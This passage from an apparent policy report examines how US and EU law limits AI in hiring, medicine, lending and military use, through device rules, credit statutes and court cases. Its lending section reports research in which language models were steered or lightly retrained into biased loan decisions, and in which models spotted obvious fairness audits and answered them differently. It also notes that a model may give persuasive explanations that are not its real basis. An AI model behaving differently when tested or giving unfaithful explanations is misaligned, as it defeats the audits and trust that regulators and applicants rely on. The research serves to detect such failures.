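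Under California's privacy regulations, an employer that relies on the ranking must notify applicants beforehand and explain on request how it used the tool. It must also let them opt out, unless it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The civil rights regulations require the employer to keep the relevant records for four years and make it liable if the ranking discriminates unlawfully. The safeguards in the budget office's memorandum would bind a federal agency but not a private employer.

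This changes if the recruiter asks for ten summaries instead of a ranking. Colorado exempts tools used solely to summarise, and the EU's exemption may cover a purely descriptive summary. But the chatbot may end its summaries by naming the strongest candidate without being asked. It may also leave out a qualification that would have won someone an interview, and the recruiter will not notice unless she reads the CV.

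## Medicine: intended use, patient data and the same model in different roles

US law restricts medical AI by both data and purpose. HIPAA restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors do with patients' records, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, according to their intended use. The two sets of rules often treat the same product differently. A program that schedules hospital appointments may read records that HIPAA protects, but it is not a medical device because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. A heart monitor sold directly to consumers can be a medical device even if HIPAA doesn't cover the readings it sends back.

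### How the FDA decides what a product is for

A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Under the US regulation 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), intended use refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A company therefore has less control over how its product is classified than under the EU's AI Act, which relies on what the provider has stated.

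In 2021, the FDA added a product's design to its regulation as evidence of intended use. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists other evidence the agency may use, including a company's internal documents, its directions to its sales force and claims it never made in public.

A company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can also count as evidence of intended use. But if the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from prior notification, the agency will not conclude that the company intends a new use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way. This exception does not protect an app that is neither authorised nor exempted, and it does not mention use by patients.

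The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) applied the regulation to Whoop, which makes a wearable fitness tracker. Whoop had added a feature that estimated users' blood pressure daily, and it argued that the feature was for wellness. The FDA replied that measuring blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also pointed to the feature's colour-coded gauge showing a target range and to Whoop's advertising of "medical-grade" insights.

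In its letter, the FDA said Whoop's disclaimers were ineffective because there was evidence of people using the feature to monitor their hypertension, but it gave no figures for how many did so. The agency mainly worried that a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment to prevent a stroke or heart attack.

### The wellness exception

Less than six months later, FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) widened the exception under which the agency does not enforce its device rules against low-risk products that companies sell only for wellness. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the exception now expressly includes wearables that estimate things such as blood pressure, blood glucose and oxygen saturation.

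The sensor must not pierce the skin, and the product may not guide treatment or claim to replace an authorised device. If it displays numbers that look like clinical measurements, the company must have validated them. The FDA's examples of acceptable products include a wristband that measures blood pressure with an optical sensor and reports it along with sleep and pulse.

That sounds a lot like Whoop's feature. In June 2026, the FDA told Whoop in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature. It cited both the new guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling, but didn't describe the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the decision. The FDA changed how it treated a product that estimates blood pressure, even though the readings were just as sensitive in 2026 as in 2025.

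A wellness product may also tell a user that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. A company whose software finds signs of a serious illness therefore has a reason to keep the warning vague, because a specific one would bring the product under the device rules. People may ignore a vague warning. The argument for the restriction is that a specific warning can frighten healthy people into having unnecessary tests, so the company should first have to show that its software works.

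Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued this guidance and its revised guidance on software for doctors without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI in the changes the paper describes.

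### Software that advises doctors

Congress created a separate exception in 2016 for some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets it. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
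- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or recommends options for prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

The ban on images and signals is a limit on the type of data, but it has little to do with sensitivity. Exempt software may analyse an HIV test result in a patient's record but not an ECG, although most patients would probably consider the HIV result more sensitive. The FDA also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a series of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, though it accepts that there is a continuum between the two.

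A hospital discharge letter counts as medical information, so a tool that reads it and suggests follow-up options to the family doctor can be exempt from the definition of a device. If the tool gives its recommendations to the patient instead, it meets that definition, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

The January revision relaxed the rule that exempt software should offer options rather than a single directive. The FDA no longer intends to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, it does not intend to enforce them against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The device rules still apply if the program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, or if it adds genetic data with no established relevance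 to the prediction.

This followed several years of complaints about the 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had discouraged useful products by imposing conditions that Congress never wrote into the law.

The requirement for independent review may be the hardest for AI developers to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. In one of its examples, a developer trains software on 100,000 cases to suggest what to do after a mammogram. The software is still a device, because doctors can't tell which information influenced its suggestions or whether the cases resemble their own patients. A developer who builds a tool on somebody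 else's general-purpose model may not know enough about the training data to explain this to doctors. The model could write a persuasive explanation for each recommendation, but the explanation might not give the real basis for it.

Software that supports urgent decisions can't meet this criterion, because a doctor has no time to check its reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse when people are in a hurry. A sepsis alert is therefore a device even if it reads only the patient's ordinary record.

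### The international risk grid

The FDA's exceptions determine whether its device rules apply, but not how dangerous a device is. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, provides a grid for judging that danger in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). The grid, which is a common reference rather than a law, combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how far the software's output determines care. Its categories range from I, with the least potential impact, to IV, with the greatest.

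| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to prevent death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. A condition is serious if good treatment matters a great deal but there is normally time to notice a mistake. Software "treats or diagnoses" if somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives" care if it helps with a diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it only sets out options or collects information.

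Data sensitivity does not affect which category software falls into in the grid. Software that decides whether a mole is malignant is in category IV, but software that photographs the mole and tracks its growth, to supplement what a doctor already knows, is in category III, even though both could use the same pictures.

Regulators can still disagree about where a product belongs. IMDRF puts software that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II because it considers the treatment not normally time-critical. The FDA describes the same function in almost the same words but concludes that it does support time-critical decisions. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if untrained people use the software without professional support, so the insulin calculator would move up to category III for a patient who used it alone.

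IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) adds detail without replacing the grid. It treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts. It also separates software that helps someone decide from software that acts under supervision, acts alone in some cases or always acts alone.

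One example in the IMDRF document shows why a doctor's review may not be enough. A program searches health records for signs of early diabetes and flags patients for a doctor to review. The doctor can correct a false alarm, but she never sees the patients the program missed. Data matters in the document mainly because it may be unreliable. Software that tracks tremor in a patient with Parkinson's disease may carry more risk if the measurements come from a consumer device rather than a regulated one, although the measurements are equally private.

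### The same heartbeat in three products

Suppose a company writes software that measures the time between heartbeats to check for the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, a disorder that can lead to a stroke. The company could sell the software in three products.

In a wellness app, the software takes pulse readings from a watch and shows the user trends alongside her sleep and exercise. If a reading is unusual, the app suggests that seeing a professional may help, without mentioning the heart disorder. The company could not be sure of qualifying for the wellness exception, because it designed the software to find a disease and the FDA may treat design as evidence of intent. The app also could not analyse an ECG and still qualify, because the FDA's wellness guidance excludes products that do.

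Apple chose to name a disease, atrial fibrillation, in describing the Apple Watch feature that FDA (2018) authorised. The feature analyses the wearer's pulse and notifies her if she may have the condition. The agency made it a Class II device, the middle of three classes, even though Apple did not intend it to provide a diagnosis. The conditions included clinical tests of the algorithm and evidence that users could interpret a notification and knew when to seek care. The feature is not for people under 22 or those already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, and a wearer who receives no notification can't conclude that her heart is healthy.

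As a doctor's aid, the software analyses readings from a portable heart monitor and recommends further tests. IMDRF puts this kind of product in category II. The FDA regulates it as a device even though a doctor makes the decision, because five heartbeat intervals in a row are enough to count as a pattern. But software that reads a cardiologist's written finding of "atrial fibrillation" and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments can be exempt, because a person, rather than the software, has interpreted the signal.

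In the autonomous version, the software makes the diagnosis and no doctor checks it. IMDRF does not give this example, but its definitions would put the software in category III if the condition is serious, or category IV if an untrained person relies on it without professional support.

| Product | What the user gets | FDA's device rules | Place on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness app | Trends, and perhaps a suggestion to see a professional | Not enforced if the product meets the wellness conditions | None, if it has no medical purpose |
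| Doctor's aid | A possible irregularity and a recommendation for tests | Apply | II |
| Autonomous diagnosis | A finding of atrial fibrillation | Apply | III or IV |

If the company sells the wellness app directly to consumers, HIPAA generally does not cover the readings either, so the app can avoid both the data-based and purpose-based limits. Avoiding both is reasonable if people use the app to plan their training, but less so if they use it to decide whether to see a cardiologist.

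### Two state laws about a single use

An insurer's decision not to pay for a treatment generally falls outside the FDA's device rules, because it neither diagnoses nor treats the patient. California regulates that decision directly through Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions.

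As in Colorado, insurers may still use an AI tool in the review if it does not rely solely on data about groups. State regulators can inspect the tool. The law also forbids insurers to use patient data beyond its intended and stated purpose. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime, and regulators can also impose administrative penalties.

Human review is the weak point, as with the recruiter and her CVs, because the law sets no minimum time for it. Inspectors could look for hasty reviews by comparing the number of denials with the hours the insurer's doctors worked.

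Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some other support if the patient consents. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make therapeutic decisions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The ban is a clear example of a purpose-based limit because it applies however little the patient reveals.

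Deciding what counts as therapy is difficult. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company could call its chatbot a companion and let people talk to it about their divorces every night. The FDA's wellness exception has a similar boundary. It doesn't cover a product that the company says will treat an anxiety disorder, but it can cover one that tracks sleep and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety".

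Illinois can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The total would be small for a large AI company if the state counted the whole product as one violation, but could be very large if it counted each user as a separate violation.

### Chatbots that read medical records

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of its chatbot where American users can connect their medical records and data from fitness apps. Anthropic announced a similar option for Claude the same month. A user can ask what a test result means or how to prepare for an appointment, and the chatbot can take her whole medical history into account. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not to provide diagnosis or treatment.

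HIPAA generally does not cover the copy of a medical record that a user shares with ChatGPT Health, so she depends partly on OpenAI's promise not to train its main models on conversations there. Schneier's objection to limits on use applies here, because OpenAI could later change its promise.

The FDA's position on such chatbots depends on their intended use. Its guidance on decision support treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, although under other policies the agency may choose not to enforce the rules. If a user uploads ten years of records and asks whether to stop taking a drug, an answer of yes or no looks very much like a treatment recommendation. The Whoop letter suggests that a disclaimer would not settle the matter if the product's design indicated a medical purpose, and collecting complete medical records is some evidence of one. The agency was later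 more lenient towards Whoop, but that wouldn't necessarily help such a chatbot, because the wellness exception excludes products that guide treatment.

A provider's knowledge of how people use its chatbot could also count against it. OpenAI said at the launch that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. This is strong evidence that very many people ask a general-purpose chatbot health questions, but weaker evidence that they ignore the disclaimer, because the total includes anyone who asks for a low-salt recipe or the meaning of a word on a prescription.

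A better test would take a random sample of health conversations and count how many users ask for a diagnosis or a treatment decision. Researchers would then have to ask those users whether they followed the disclaimer, for example by taking the chatbot's answer to a doctor, or acted against it, for example by stopping their tablets. The FDA didn't have such a count for Whoop either when it sent the warning letter.

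## Finance: whether withholding data prevents harmful decisions

Lending is a good place to test whether controlling the data that goes into a decision controls the decision. Lenders record who applied, what terms they offered and who repaid, and American law has barred them from considering race or sex for about fifty years. Controlling the data mostly doesn't control the decision, although bans on particular data are still somewhat useful.

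### Three American statutes

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a car loan. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 protects a category of data, the nonpublic personal information that financial companies hold about their customers, including her account balance and the income she wrote on the form. The bank must keep this information secure, explain its sharing practices and, with many exceptions, let her opt out before it gives the information to an unrelated company. But the Act does little to limit the bank's own decisions, so the bank may run ten years of her payments through a model and refuse the loan because of what she bought.

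The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricts credit reports by purpose. A credit bureau may release a report about a person only for a "permissible purpose", such as a decision about credit or insurance, a decision about a job (if the applicant agrees in writing), or a court order. A bank qualifies if the person has asked it for a loan, but a curious neighbour does not. Bureaus must make their customers identify themselves and certify what they want the reports for, so they act as gatekeepers, which many other purpose-based limits lack. Once the bank has the report, though, it can use it in a good lending model or a bad one. The Act also restricts one type of data by generally forbidding lenders to obtain or use medical information when they decide whether to lend.

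The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits a bank from discriminating against a credit applicant because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex, marital status or (with some exceptions) age, or because her income comes from public assistance. If the bank refuses her, it must normally tell her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and either give specific reasons or explain that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the bank can't just say that her score was too low, but it could say that her income was insufficient for the amount she requested.

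ECOA regulates lending decisions, but in practice most lenders comply largely by limiting the data their software uses. They leave protected characteristics out of their models, and outside mortgage lending they are generally not allowed to ask applicants their race.

### A lender that never sees the group

Withholding data on applicants' group membership may do little to stop a lender from favouring one group over another. Suppose a lender without this data receives applications from 1,000 people in each of two groups, and that one postcode is home to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the lender approves everyone in that postcode and refuses everyone else, it approves 800 people from the first group and 200 from the second.

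Someone who guessed each applicant's group from the postcode alone would be correct for 1,600 of the 2,000 applicants, even though the lender could truthfully say that its software contained no information labelled "group".

These numbers don't prove that the rule is unfair, because they don't include who would have repaid. If 90% of applicants would repay wherever they live, the postcode is useless for predicting default, and the lender has turned away 180 good borrowers from the first group and 720 from the second. If instead 95% of people in the favoured postcode would repay and only 60% of people elsewhere, the lender has a commercial reason for its rule, but it still refuses 480 people in the second group who would have repaid.

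Suppose a regulator now bans the use of postcodes, and the lender switches to approving anyone who shops at a certain supermarket. Three quarters of the people in the favoured postcode shop there and a quarter of the people elsewhere, whichever group they belong to. The lender then approves 650 people from the first group and 350 from the second. The ban has halved the gap to 300 people, and the regulator must decide whether to ban the use of supermarket data too.

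American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. "Disparate treatment" means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, which includes using postcodes in order to exclude a protected group. "Disparate impact" means using a neutral rule that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification. A lender who used postcodes with no intent to exclude anyone could be liable only for disparate impact.

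### Gillis's case against policing inputs

In 2019 a man complained that Apple's credit card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife's. The bank replied that its algorithms were not given customers' gender. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but the bank's reply alone could not have shown this, because an algorithm can still disadvantage women by using other data that correlates with gender.

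In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the American law professor Talia Gillis calls such reasoning a fallacy. She argues that a model can use a characteristic nobody gave it, because other data about a person contains much the same information. To demonstrate this, she created a hypothetical lender and gave it real mortgage applications from Boston, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. She trained a machine-learning model on 2,000 applicants, then used it to predict the default risk of another 2,000.

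The applications do not record who repaid, so Gillis had to simulate defaults. She fitted a model to the lenders' actual rejections and scaled the results to match published default rates. Her figures for default risk are therefore illustrative and do not measure actual defaults in Boston.

Gillis tested three ways of controlling inputs. The first is to remove the protected characteristic. She removed age and tried to predict from the other variables whether an applicant was older than the local median. The prediction scored 0.84, meaning that given one older and one younger applicant at random, the model would rank them correctly 84% of the time. For marital status the score was 0.9. These results do not depend on the simulated defaults, and Gillis expects lenders with richer data, such as shopping records, to predict these characteristics even more accurately.

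The second way is to remove proxies as well. When Gillis removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants shrank but did not disappear. It shrank partly because the model had less information, which pushed everyone's predictions closer together. Proxies are also hard to identify. Gillis reports that ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether an applicant was Black better than the postcode did. The scores in her text contradict this (0.86 for postcodes and 0.79 for the mortgage variables), but her description of the curves suggests that she swapped the two labels.

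The third way is to allow only inputs that a regulator has approved, such as income and existing debt. In the simulation, this made predictions less accurate. It could also exclude people whom traditional data describes badly. Gillis cites official estimates from 2010 that 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had one too thin or old to score. A lender that counts rent payments might accept some of them. The lender Upstart reported, based on its own analysis, that its model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower.

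Withholding race from a lender can widen the gap in predicted risk between minority and white applicants. In one simulation, minority applicants are as able as white applicants but face discrimination in college admissions, so fewer of them have degrees. A lender that ignores race treats the lack of a degree as an equally bad sign for everyone. A lender that considers race can learn that lacking a degree is a weaker sign of risk for minority applicants, which brings the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

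This evidence shows that banning inputs cannot guarantee a fair result, but not that every model reconstructs what the lender removed. Reconstructing someone's age improves a model's predictions only if age helps to predict default and the other variables don't already contain whatever makes it useful. Gillis accepts that the danger is smaller when a characteristic merely stands in for something the lender can measure directly, such as wealth.

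### Testing the prices instead

Gillis proposes that regulators test what a model does. The lender would choose its data and build its model. The regulator would then run that model on hypothetical borrowers the lender had not seen and compare the resulting prices.

One possible test is whether people in similar situations get similar prices. Another is whether the new model widens the price gap compared with the lender's old method. Either test could catch a lender that set prices by postcode, even if it had switched to using data on which supermarkets its customers use.

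The difficulty is deciding who counts as similar. If the regulator compares only people with the same income and debts, the postcode lender fails. If it also treats the postcode as a legitimate difference, the lender passes with the same 800 and 200 approvals. Gillis says this is a moral choice that cannot be settled with data, and she leaves the exact standard open because lawyers disagree about what discrimination law is for. Regulation B is clearer for lenders because it specifies which information they must leave off the form.

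### What happened to 79,251 real loans

A newer study, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), uses real repayments instead of simulated defaults. It analyses 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, using records from a large American online lending platform whose software approved and priced loans without human involvement. The records included every variable that the platform's model used. Race and sex were estimated from names and addresses because the platform had not recorded them.

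The researchers compared the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn about the same return, and an unusually high return suggests that the lender charged that group too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. So the platform appears to have overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers, relative to their risk.

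The platform withheld its actual risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same variables, without race or sex. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated that of Black borrowers. The platform's interest rates pointed the same way, because among people paying the same rate, women defaulted less than men and Black borrowers more than white ones. The researchers then added race and sex to their model, which corrected both errors. They estimated what would change if the platform used it:

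| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Up 1.5 percentage points | Little change |
| Men | Down 0.5 points | Up 0.3 points |
| Black borrowers | Down 3 points | Up 0.8 points |
| Other racial and ethnic groups | Up 1 point | Little change |

A lender may not legally use a model that includes race and sex. Adding them also barely changed the model's overall accuracy, which rose from 0.665 to 0.667 on the scale Gillis used. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have little reason to notice that it was mispricing loans to particular groups.

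The study supports Gillis's claim that nobody can predict the effect of a ban by reading the list of inputs. It also suggests that considering race doesn't always help minority borrowers. It helped them in Gillis's hypothetical example, but on this platform Black applicants would have received fewer loans and paid more for some of those they did get. People who want equal prices for equal risks would see this as a correction, while people who want lending to reduce the effects of past discrimination would see it as a harm. More repayment data won't settle that disagreement.

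The test could also miss a lender that refused good minority applicants outright, because it measures only the price of loans that the platform made. For example, the postcode lender might earn the same returns on its 800 loans as on its other 200.

### Audits of language models

A language model can read an applicant's explanation of a missed payment, which older scoring software usually can't. Language models generally predict default from tables of numbers less well than specialised models do, so lenders are more likely to combine the two than to let a chatbot approve mortgages by itself. The usual test for bias is to send the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

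For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, made 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The main model they tested, Google's Gemma-3-12B, approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence.

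The researchers then examined the numbers the model computes between reading the application and answering. After the model had read the name, the average difference between the two groups grew through nearly all of the 48 layers of computation. When the researchers amplified this difference and added it back in the middle layers, they could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Pushing in one direction changed many decisions, while pushing in the other changed few. In a second model, Qwen2.5, the direction that changed more decisions was the opposite one.

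An ordinary applicant can't alter a bank's model this way. But Tripathy and Buckmann also produced biased decisions by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters, and by having another language model revise the instructions without asking it for bias. If a lender adapts a model after it has been tested, the test results may therefore no longer apply. The models were small and are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that tests of outputs can miss something than of how current models behave.

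A lender could respond by deleting the names, an input ban that is easy to apply. This would remove the signal used in this experiment, but a long letter may still reveal a person's background in other ways, as the experiments with anonymised Reddit posts suggest.

The tests may also mislead. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about loans, jobs and medical triage to five models. An earlier study of applications for charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated people one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked people side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran also found the advantage in ratings, but it was about half as large. Their jobs test ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier study's, but their lending test was not precise enough to do so.

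Models favoured whoever was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic difference measured. They also nearly always identified obvious audits. When two applications differed in only one detail, the models declared a tie, whether that detail was the applicant's race or a hobby. A regulator who tests a lender's model with such pairs may therefore learn mainly how it handles them, rather than how it treats real applicants. Gillis's test would need realistic borrowers, in random order, and enough of them to detect a small difference.

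### What a ban on inputs still achieves

Gillis concedes that the main advantage of banning an input is that a lender can prove it complied. A human loan officer who has met an applicant cannot forget her race, and a court can only guess whether it influenced him. Software never receives a variable that the lender leaves out, and an inspector can confirm the omission if the lender has documented its inputs. That check takes an afternoon, while an outcome test requires a dataset, a statistician and an agreed definition of fairness.

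The ban also stops the crudest discrimination. Without it, a lender could charge Black applicants more and defend the practice with default statistics. Many people would object even if the statistics were correct, because they think the price of a loan shouldn't depend on race. They consider the ban fair in itself, regardless of Coots and colleagues' profit figures.

Banning lenders from using a fact about someone works best when little other data reveals it. Lenders can often work out a borrower's rough age, but a recent diagnosis may not show up in her bank account for months, so the ban on medical information may protect her during that time. Bans are least effective for facts that affect where people live, what they earn and what they buy, because data on those things can reveal them.

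A lender that never collects data on race can't easily check whether its decisions harm people of a particular race. The platform in Coots and colleagues' study had to guess its customers' race for the audit, and such guesses can understate disparities. Regulators could keep this information out of the lending model but still give it to auditors. American mortgage lenders already report applicants' race to the government, and Gillis used that data. The EU's AI Act similarly lets providers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems.

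### When a credit score is the decision

European law also deals with companies that avoid responsibility by saying someone else made the decision. The German company SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that the bank had made the decision.

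The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. The Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say that a person had made the final decision, SCHUFA could say that it had only calculated the score, and the woman would have no protection from either. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores.

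SCHUFA therefore needs one of Article 22's exceptions: the person's explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or a law with suitable safeguards. Under the ruling, the same score may count as a decision if a bank follows it automatically but not if the bank treats it as a minor consideration, so SCHUFA has to know how each bank uses its scores.

Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate through an automated assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach that result. Sending her the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must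 show that part to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

Such an explanation would expose the postcode lender quickly, because each rejected applicant would learn that she would have got the loan at another address. It would reveal less if the model combined a thousand small clues. An applicant also sees only her own case, so she could receive an accurate explanation and never learn that the lender had refused 800 people from her group and 200 from the other. The reasons for refusal that lenders must give under ECOA have the same limit.

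From December 2027, the AI Act will add duties for companies that build and use AI intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. Annex III classes this AI as high-risk whatever data it uses, but makes an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A bank could run the same payment records through similar models for both purposes and face heavy duties only for the credit model.

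There is a case for the exception, since a bank may need to stop a stolen card within seconds and can't fully explain its methods without helping thieves. But a customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account may be unable to pay her rent, which can be worse than not getting a loan. A lender might also be tempted to describe a doubtful applicant as a fraud risk instead of a credit risk. The product's name should not determine whether the exception applies, because a tool that also evaluates creditworthiness has that purpose too. The GDPR applies whether or not the exception does.

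### American rules at the end of 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main American regulator, was narrowing its rules while European courts were extending the rules on scoring. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a neutral lending practice could be illegal because of its results. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes the test and states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, traces the change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

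Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The agency therefore concentrates on what the lender meant to do and which characteristics the lender considered. Gillis argues that this evidence becomes uninformative once a model sets the price.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability still applies to most home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and that the rule does not change state laws that recognise it. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and the CFPB cannot overrule that decision. The rule most affects credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some business lending. The 79,251 loans that Coots and colleagues studied all fell into these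 categories.

If the postcode lender offers mortgages, rejected applicants can still challenge the gap between 800 and 200 approvals under federal law. If it offers personal loans, the CFPB will probably do nothing unless it finds evidence that the lender chose the postcode to exclude the second group. The CFPB argues that the text of ECOA, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, doesn't allow claims about effects. Applicants could rely on state law where it helps them, or ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept that reading. In Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, a former senior CFPB official called the rule an invitation to big companies to discriminate.

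In April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies also replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models.

In the new guidance, the agencies advise banks to begin with a clear statement of what a model is for, to check the model more rigorously if its purpose is important or a lot of money depends on it, and to analyse it again before using it for something else. They warn that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misapplies it. A bank would be ignoring this advice if it used a model built for targeting advertisements to refuse loans.

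This is still weak protection for applicants. The guidance defines model risk by the financial harm that may follow, and it doesn't recommend that banks compare results by sex or race. It does recommend comparing predictions with what later happened, and a bank that did this separately for each group could find the kind of error that Coots and colleagues found. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

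The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a conventional model that predicts default from a table of numbers but not a language model that reads the applicant's letter, even if both contribute to the same refusal. The agencies say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls for the language model. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI, including generative models. ECOA makes no such distinction, so a bank that refuses someone because of what a language model wrote about her letter still owes her specific reasons.

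## Military AI and the dispute over who sets the limits

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military uses, so some of the most specific limits on them have come from model suppliers' contracts. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's model Claude under both data-based and purpose-based limits.

The government limited what data Claude could handle, while Anthropic limited what Claude could be used for. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for unclassified information up to Impact Level 5. It also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which let the company support classified projects. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive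 cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The contract's limits on use and the rules on data could not replace each other. An analyst allowed to put a file into Claude could still break the contract by using Claude to track thousands of Americans listed in the file. An officer planning a delivery of blankets would comply with the contract, but would break the data rules if he pasted a Secret map into a Level 5 system.

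### From negotiation to blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

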